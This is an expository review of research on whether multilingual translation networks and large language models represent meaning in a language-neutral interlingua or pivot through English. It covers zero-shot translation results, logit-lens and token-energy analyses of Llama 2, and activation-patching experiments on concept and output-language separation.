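An interlingua would have to represent the meaning of whole sentences, so a model can share directions for grammatical number or sentence structure across languages without having one. The main alternative is a pivot, in which the model converts its input into one real language, usually English, and works from that. Researchers looked for an interlingua in neural translation systems before they looked in language models.

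### Translation without direct training

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network to translate among several languages, using the same parameters for all of them. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder produces the translation from them. They changed an ordinary translation system only by adding a marker at the start of each source sentence to specify the target language.

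The network could then translate between languages never paired in its training data, which is called zero-shot translation. The table compares several ways to translate from Portuguese to Spanish. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human translation.

| System | Portuguese–Spanish training data | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model for Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | None | 21.6 |
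| One model for both pairs in both directions | None | 24.8 |
| Two separate systems, translating through English | None | 30.9 |
| A system for Portuguese to Spanish only | All available | 31.5 |
| The model for both directions, with brief extra training | A small amount | 31.8 |

Translating through English scored 6 to 9 points higher than zero-shot translation. In a larger model, translating Spanish to Japanese through English scored 18.0, compared with 9.1 for zero-shot. Whatever the languages shared inside these networks was therefore a worse intermediary than written English. But a small amount of direct training on Portuguese and Spanish closed the gap for that pair, so the network must already have had most of what it needed to translate between them.

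Johnson and colleagues took the difference between the two zero-shot models as a sign of an interlingua. The additional data trained the better model to translate from Spanish and into Portuguese, the opposite of what the test required, but its score still rose. A simpler explanation is that the other model could fit its training data without learning to use the target-language marker. It was trained to translate Portuguese only into English and English only into Spanish, so the source language alone determined the target. The better model was trained to translate English into both Spanish and Portuguese, so it had to use the marker.

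Low zero-shot scores don't rule out an interlingua, because a good translation into the wrong language also gets a very low BLEU score. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) identified output in the wrong language as the main cause of poor zero-shot performance. A network could represent a sentence's meaning well and still translate it into the wrong language.

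The output language can also change while the meaning stays much the same. When Johnson and colleagues blended the markers for two target languages, the output usually switched from one language to the other instead of mixing them. As they shifted the weight from Russian to Belarusian, the translation of "I wonder what they'll do next!" changed from Russian to Ukrainian and then to Belarusian.

Their best-known evidence for an interlingua is a t-SNE plot. They took 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean, translated each version into the other two languages, and plotted the vectors that the decoder received from the encoder at each step. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and tends to keep neighbours together. The vectors clustered by sentence rather than by language.

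Such clusters are evidence of weak alignment, where a sentence's nearest neighbours are its translations. They don't show that the vectors lack information about the language. In the model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, the pattern also broke down for many zero-shot translations, the ones that most needed an interlingua. These formed a large region of their own, away from the same sentences in the trained directions, and tended to have lower BLEU scores. Across sentences, the correlation between BLEU and distance from the trained directions was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in BLEU.

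### A system for 103 languages

*Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar system, trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. It uses SVCCA to compare the system's representations of about 3,000 sentences, each available in every language.

The encoder's representations grouped by language family, and often by branches within a family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even though the Serbian data was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian data in Latin script. In higher layers, the grouping depended less on script and more on family. When the system translated into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar in higher encoder layers, but the researchers describe them as "far from perfectly aligned".

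English sentences provide stronger evidence against a complete interlingua. Their representations diverged in the higher encoder layers depending on the target language, whereas an interlingua would represent a sentence the same way for every target. The marker inevitably adds some information about the target, but a constant shift for each target language would not affect SVCCA, so the target seems to affect how the encoder represents the sentence itself.

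### The logit lens

A decoder model has no separate encoder whose output might be an interlingua, so researchers examine its middle layers. The usual tool is the logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used on factual questions. It applies the model's output step to the vector at an earlier layer ℓ:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,h^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where the matrix U has one row (an output embedding) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

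Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower), and the model had to produce "花". The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly.

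In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40 layers, and the predictions were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was the same in the smaller versions and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

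The English words have at least three possible explanations. Llama 2 might work in English and translate the result. It might work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Or the English might come from the lens, which can only map a vector to tokens that the model could output.

### Evidence that models work in English

The order of events fits an English pivot, since the correct English word appears before the correct Chinese one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) provide evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, they steered models by adding vectors to the models' representations. Vectors computed from English text worked better than ones computed from text in the language of the prompt, as we would expect if the models worked in English. But models learn from far more English text,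 so their English vectors may be more accurate.

Schut and colleagues also found that English appears mainly for content words, while function words often appear in the language of the text. The models therefore don't seem to produce a complete English sentence internally and then translate it.

A pivot might also affect the content of an answer. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, asked questions whose answers vary between countries, such as when the school year starts in Japan (April). The lens first showed answers that suited the culture of the language dominating the middle layers, and later layers moved towards answers that suited the output language. This would be a more serious bias than a detour through English vocabulary. However, there were few questions, and an answer such as "September" might come first because it is common in the training text,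 whatever language the model works in.

### Concepts that lie closer to English

Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation based on language-neutral concepts. A simplified version of their model shows how the lens can display English even if the representation is no more English than Chinese. Suppose each vector has three entries. The first records the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second records how strongly the vector expresses the concept of a flower, and the third holds other information about the context. Let the output embedding of "flower" be (−1, 2, 0) and that of "花" be (1, 1, 0), so the English word has the stronger link to the concept, as it might after training mostly on English.

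A middle layer might then contain the vector (0, 3, 10), which is neutral between the languages. Its dot product is 6 with "flower" and 3 with "花", so the lens makes "flower" about 20 times as probable as "花". If the last layers change the first entry from 0 to 3, the scores become 3 and 6, and "花" becomes about 20 times as probable as "flower". The last layers have added the output language to a concept that was already there, without translating an English word into Chinese.

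The third entry is much larger than the others, but it has no effect on either score. To estimate how much of a real vector is invisible to the lens in this way, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy E:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)},$$

where $u_t$ is the output embedding of token t and v is the size of the vocabulary. The numerator measures how closely the vector h lines up with the output embeddings, and the denominator measures how closely they line up with one another. On average, $E^2$ is therefore 1 for the output embeddings themselves.

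In the largest Llama 2 model, the energy E stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to about 0.3 as the Chinese word became dominant. In the layers where English dominated, the vectors were evidently not just the embeddings of English words. Low energy is compatible with language-neutral concepts but doesn't prove that they are there, because the hidden part of the vector could contain anything, including more information about English.

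The semantic hub hypothesis, which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to more kinds of input. Under this hypothesis, a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are sentences in different languages, computer code or images. The logit lens then shows words from the language that dominates the training text. English words in the representation of an image are hard to explain as translation, since there was no foreign text to translate. They are less surprising if the lens matches a concept to the nearest available word, although models also tend to learn about images from English captions.

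### What the lens leaves out

In the example with three entries, "the concept lies closer to English" and "the lens favours English" describe the same geometry. The two claims differ only if the closeness to English affects what the model does, not just what the lens displays. The steering experiments and the questions about culture provide some evidence that it does.

Other results suggest that the lens exaggerates the role of English. In one of Wendler and colleagues' tasks, the model had to repeat a word. In Chinese, where every test word was a single token, the Chinese word became probable at the same time as its English translation or earlier. In French, German and Russian, where only 55%, 43% and 13% of the words were single tokens, the English translation became probable first. When the tokenizer splits a word, the lens can measure the probability of only its first piece, which could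 also begin many other words. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore reflect which words have their own tokens.

The lens can also miss information that a probe finds easily. For example, it can display English words at a layer where a probe can clearly detect that the text is Chinese. Researchers could reduce this mismatch by training a separate map from each layer to the final output, a method called the tuned lens. Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because the map would learn to turn any English representation into the Chinese answer, hiding the effect they wanted to study.

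### Models trained on more Japanese

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, other languages should appear there in models trained on a different mix of languages. Zhong and colleagues tested this on three 13-billion-parameter models, using 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese.

| Model | Training text | Main language in the middle layers for Japanese tasks |
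| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese |

In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the task was entirely in Japanese, so English is not a necessary intermediate step. Harrasse and colleagues' small model trained without any English also had its most multilingual features in the middle layers.

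Chinese and French were both rare in LLM-jp's training text. In the model's middle layers, Japanese words were more probable than English ones when the output was Chinese, and less probable when it was French. A single fixed pivot can't explain this difference, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the model uses whichever of its two main languages is closer to the target.

Shared characters may explain some of the pattern. The researchers chose words that are written differently in Japanese and Chinese, but some pairs still overlap. For example, the word for "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. They calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order, so if the first character is a separate token, a high probability for the Chinese word also raises the probability of the Japanese one. Swallow was also an exception to the pattern. When it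 translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable with French as the target.

These results are evidence against English as a universal working language, but they don't show whether the concepts favor certain languages or are neutral and only look biased because of the lens. More Japanese training text could move the concepts closer to Japanese words, or it could give Japanese words better output embeddings, which would change what the lens displays.

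### Patching a concept from other languages

Patching avoids this problem because it tests what the later layers do with a vector, without using the lens to interpret it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues stored vectors while a model translated a word from German to Italian, then inserted them into a prompt that asked it to translate a different word from French to Chinese. When they patched the last token of the prompt, the inserted vector began to determine the output language at an earlier layer than it did the concept. Language and concept are therefore at least partly separable.

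Dumas and colleagues then averaged the vectors for the same concept over several languages. The model could use the averaged vectors, and translation improved. If each language represented the concept in its own way, the average should have been hard for the model to use, particularly in a language that contributed nothing to it.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate the procedure with the concepts "mill" and "skirt":

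1. Ask the model to translate "molino", Spanish for "mill", into English. Store the vectors at the last token of "molino", from a chosen layer upwards.
2. Do the same for a translation of "mill" from Polish to Russian, and average the two sets of vectors at each layer.
3. Ask the model to translate "seelik", Estonian for "skirt", into French. Replace the vectors at the last token of "seelik" with the averages.
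4. Check whether the model writes "moulin", French for "mill".

If it does, the vectors have changed the concept but not the output language. Neither French nor Estonian contributed to the average, so the model must be able to express in French a concept taken from other languages.

Körner and colleagues applied this to EuroLLM-1.7B at 26 points during training, with 256 pairs of nouns and up to 56 combinations of source languages. They left English out of the averages. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the right word at least as often as when it translated the same concept normally.

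They also tried vectors from a prompt that simply copied an English word. If the model worked in English, these vectors should have been the best. Early in training, they were the best when the output was English. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they were no better than the averages from other languages, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against English as the working language, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the averages combined many prompts, which would cancel some of the noise, while the English vectors came from one.

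Leaving English out of the averages doesn't rule out a pivot either. If the model converted both the Spanish and the Polish word into an internal version of English "mill", the average of their vectors would also represent English "mill" and would work just as well. English words with two meanings could distinguish a pivot from an interlingua. Spanish "primavera" means only the season of spring. French uses "printemps" for the season and "ressort" for the spring in a mattress. If patching the vector for "primavera" sometimes made the model write "ressort", the concept would probably have passed through the English word.

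### Early sharing and apparent gains

The patches worked from early in EuroLLM's training, so Körner and colleagues inferred that the model does not first build a complete set of concepts for each language and merge them much later. This seems to conflict with Riemenschneider and Frank's finding that concepts in BLOOM became less tied to one language as training went on, but much of the merging in EuroLLM could have happened before the first checkpoint. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so 26 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart.

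Alignment with the shared concepts also varied by language. Patching helped most for English output, less for Chinese and least for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. Translation into and out of less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added text translated among many languages rather than mainly to and from English. They also increased the share of high-quality text then, so the added translations may not be the only cause.

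Some of the gains from patching came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM translated it as "avocado", a valid translation that the test counted as wrong because the expected answer was "attorney". With the averaged vectors, it answered "attorney". The vectors came from languages whose words for "attorney" don't also mean "avocado", so they supplied information that the French word lacked. Similarly, patching changed the translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow".

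Patching also made the model less likely to copy the source word. Before patching, the model left French "tour" unchanged, since "tour" is also an English word, but after patching it wrote "tower". These cases weaken the claim that averaging gives the model a purer and more useful concept, but not the evidence for sharing, because the model still had to use vectors from other languages to select the expected meaning.

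Native speakers who checked the patched outputs found that wrong answers were more often related to the right one than unrelated. The model might write "dress" for "skirt", or "drink" for "liquor". A test that accepts only exact matches therefore underestimates how much of the concept the vectors carry.

### Choosing a language before choosing the words

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find when a model selects the output language and when it has the content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For instance, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the same layer of the failing run.

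One experiment compared vectors from three sources: a successful prompt for the same sentence (matched), a successful prompt for a different sentence (shuffled), and the average of all successful prompts. If all three have the same effect, the effect can't depend on the sentence's content. If only the matched vector helps, it must contain information about that sentence.

In Gemma, patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layer 16, all three kinds of vector switched most of the output to English when the successful prompt had asked for English. The researchers scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which counts matching letters and words. The improvement over the unpatched output rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16 with matched vectors, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with shuffled ones. The shuffled vectors came from the wrong sentences but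 worked just as well, because they supplied only the language and the model still took the content from the rest of its own prompt.

At layer 17, the vectors' content began to matter. For pairs in which both prompts asked for the same language, the matched vectors raised the score by 1.8 points and the shuffled ones lowered it by 2.4. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matched vectors rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled ones stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

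The choice between closely related target languages came later still. The table gives the layer at which each effect began.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The separation was less sharp in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers and the content already had a small effect at layer 13. The last column is also less certain than the others. In Gemma, patching changed Norwegian to Swedish in only 12% of cases and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%, so most of the information that distinguishes these languages may be at other positions in the prompt.

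The reading test is weaker evidence about content than it looks. Each answer was one of four letters, and by layer 17 the patched model usually gave the same letter as the successful run, so the vector may have contained little more than the letter the model had already chosen. The translation results don't have this problem, since a single letter can't improve the translation of a whole sentence.

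The order of the first two stages suggests another explanation for what Wendler and colleagues saw, which is that English is the model's default output language rather than the language it works in. If the last token's vector already favours English when the content arrives, the logit lens will display the content as an English word, even if the content itself belongs to no language. Later layers would then only have to change the language.

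Qian and Scherrer have not fully established that default. In the patches that produced English, the successful prompt had asked for English, so the vector could have carried that instruction. They point out that most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24, but they group English with other common Latin-script languages, which also took effect early. They also checked the default with the logit lens. As Gemma translated into Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. But the source sentence was in English, and the lens may favour English anyway. A better test would be to patch a vector from a successful Hindi-to-Chinese prompt into a failing one at layer 16. If the model then wrote English, that would be stronger evidence for the default, because neither prompt contains or requests English.
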